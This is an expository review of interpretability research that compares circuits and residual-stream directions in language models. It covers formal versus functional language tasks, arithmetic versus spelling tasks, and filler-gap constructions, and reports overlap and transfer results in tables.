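Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain handles language in a network separate from the areas for reasoning and for knowledge about the world. To see whether language models have a similar division, Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks about linguistic form with five "functional" tasks, in which a model uses language to do something else.

The formal tasks are subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", the wug test, naming a category ("Roses are a type of"), and choosing between "ever", which normally needs a negative context, and "never". The functional tasks are IOI, colored objects, tracking which object is in which box, predicting an end year, and naming a country's capital. The researchers also reversed the last task, so that the model had to name the country from its capital. The models come from five families and have 2 to 8 billion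 parameters. For each task, the researchers ran EAP-IG on 500 examples and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

The 2025 preprint of the article gives these medians for edge circuits:

| Pair of tasks | Jaccard index | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

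The formal circuits share barely more edges with one another than with the functional ones, so overlap gives little sign of a network for grammar. Nearly all the overlaps exceed chance, since two random circuits that each contain 2% of the edges would have a Jaccard index of about 0.01. The clearest groups are pairs or triples of similar tasks. The two capital-city tasks have an index of 0.43, and IOI, colored objects and box tracking average 0.27. The similarity that Merullo and colleagues found between IOI and colored objects in GPT-2 therefore also appears in larger models. However, 0.27 is well below the average of 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found when they repeatedly searched for the same circuit.

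Every circuit contained all the MLP blocks, and most of the edges common to all circuits connect one MLP block to another. These common edges, which look like shared infrastructure, account for little of the overlap between circuits. When the researchers left them out, the median overlap index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

To check whether functional tasks overlap with formal ones only because their prompts are in English, the team added two tasks without sentences: symbolic arithmetic (in Llama-3 8B only) and repeating the last of four random tokens. These two tasks' average index with the formal tasks was 0.09, so English wording does not fully explain the overlap.

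Cross-task faithfulness separates formal from functional tasks better. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits solve them best, all five formal tasks fell into one group and the functional tasks into another, except for the capital-city tasks, which formed their own pair. The division was clearer when the circuits consisted of whole components or single neurons.

Hanna and colleagues trust this measure more than overlap because it gives important edges more weight. The journal version proposes that formal tasks draw on a broad pool of shared mechanisms, several of which may be able to solve the same task. Two searches could then find different mechanisms from the pool, which would explain low overlap together with some transfer.

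That reading is plausible, but the transfer is weak. The median of 0.11 means a typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the distance between the corrupted and the clean result on another formal task, which would leave the model with the wrong answer in the wug example. The evidence for a shared procedure is stronger for some tasks than for the whole group. Among circuits made of whole components, which include about a quarter of the model, those for agreement and for "never" did fairly well on each other's task, on the wug test and on pronouns.

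Agreement, pronouns and the wug test all require the model to carry a property of an earlier word, such as number or gender, to the final position. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a signal for singular and plural in the agreement task, and adding it to a wug prompt could test whether this step is the same in both tasks. If the model's answer changed from "trults" to "trult", the two tasks would share this signal as well as a set of edges.

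### The look of a sum and the work it requires

Kisako and colleagues designed their tasks to separate how a prompt looks from the computation it requires. The same expressions appear as arithmetic problems in digits ("2 * 1 + 3"), as arithmetic problems in number words, and in a task that asks the model only to spell out the expression. Another task asks the model to convert the words back to digits. They also included grade-school word problems, three grammar and vocabulary tasks, and two parsing tasks. Each circuit contains the 2.5% of edges with the largest estimated effects.

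These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit and each column the task it ran on:

| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Word problems | Spelling out | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
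| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words are nearly interchangeable, although the prompts and answers use different vocabularies. The circuits for the two spelling tasks also transfer to each other almost perfectly (0.94 and 0.97), even though each task's input is the other's output. Both results fit Kisako and colleagues' conclusion that circuits depend on the computation a task requires rather than on how the prompt looks.

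The comparison between calculating and spelling out supports it less well. The spelling circuit scores 0.48 on sums in digits, four fifths of the sum circuit's score, although spelling requires no calculation. This is probably because the corrupted prompts for both tasks contain different numbers from the originals, so any edge that helps carry the numbers to the end of the prompt will appear in both circuits. The spelling circuit also does about as well on word problems as the sum circuit (0.78 and 0.80), so the transfer from sums to word problems may come from reading numbers rather than adding them. The word problems are also weak evidence because Qwen3-8B solves only 37% of them.

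The fixed circuit size partly explains why spelling circuits transfer to other tasks. Spelling out is an easy task and may need fewer than the 2.5% of edges that each circuit contains. When Kisako and colleagues kept only the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85, the spelling circuits transferred less to other tasks, and the boundary between calculating and spelling became clearer.

Gemma 2 2B is an exception to the main pattern. On sums in digits, its circuit for sums in words scores 0.26, about the same as its spelling circuit at 0.25, while its circuit for sums in digits scores 0.41. Gemma gets only 41% of the sums in words right, so its circuit for those sums may partly describe how the model fails.

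The two parsing tasks test for a link between arithmetic and grammar, which both involve nested structure. In one, the model must identify which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it must identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". In Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic circuit scores 0.57 on its own task and 0.14 on the sentences, and the sentence circuit scores 0.69 on its own task and 0.18 on the expressions.

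Arithmetic parsing doesn't seem to be part of calculating. The circuit for sums in digits scores 0.36 on parsing, little more than the circuits for agreement (0.31) and pronouns (0.35), so its score isn't good evidence that a model parses an expression before calculating it. Part of the transfer from the grammar circuits is an artifact of scoring only the first token of the answer. Most of the grammar and vocabulary circuits did worse when the researchers scored complete answers.

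In Qwen3-8B, the sum circuits score near 0 on agreement, which fits the separation between arithmetic and grammar that Kisako and colleagues report. The separation is less complete in Llama-3.1-8B, where the circuit for sums in digits scores 0.25 on agreement and the agreement circuit scores 0.23 on sums in digits.

### Moving a gap from one sentence type to another

Many linguists think that some grammatical constructions share a structure even though they look different. In "I wonder what the lion ate", the word "what" is the object of "ate", although it comes earlier in the sentence. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" is a different construction, called a cleft, with the same dependency between filler and gap. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts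 and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether Pythia models process such sentences alike.

They moved a single direction in the residual stream instead of a circuit. After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end with a period. After "I know that the man liked", it needs an object such as "him". Training finds a direction a, of length one, that controls this choice. The researchers then change the activation b of one sentence using the activation s of the other:

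new activation = b + (s·a − b·a) a

If b has a value of −2 along the direction a and s has a value of 3, the intervention adds 5a and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. A successful intervention makes the model expect a period where it had expected "him". The researchers learned such directions on some constructions and used them on others. The seven constructions included direct and embedded questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalization ("Actually, the boy, the man liked").

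Two controls test for the surface explanations. One is subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other uses verbs that do or do not take an object, so the next word is again a period or "him", but the sentences have no filler. A direction that merely favored periods would also transfer to this control. In single-clause sentences, transfer to constructions left out of training was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position. This favors a shared representation of the filler-gap relation, though the experiment does not show which heads or neurons compute it.

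Directions learned on common constructions tended to transfer more widely, and rare constructions tended to benefit more from the others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that rare constructions depend on mechanisms that the model developed for frequent, similar ones. Relative clauses are the most frequent of the seven constructions, but their directions did not transfer widely, perhaps because they share few features with the rarer types. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these dependencies, cites topicalization as a typical example of a construction that benefits from others. In the original experiments, however, topicalization benefited surprisingly little for such a rare construction.

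Other results suggest that transfer depends partly on surface features. Even within one construction, transfer was stronger when both sets of sentences had people as fillers, or both had things. In the usual linguistic accounts, a sentence has the same structure whether its filler is "who" or "what".

Directions learned on single-clause sentences also worked poorly when the filler and its gap were in different clauses. They had an effect on the first few words, where the two kinds of sentence can't yet be told apart. The effect dropped at the first verb and gradually returned toward the last verb, where the gap can occur. If the model marked an open filler the same way until it found the gap, the directions should have kept working on the words in between.
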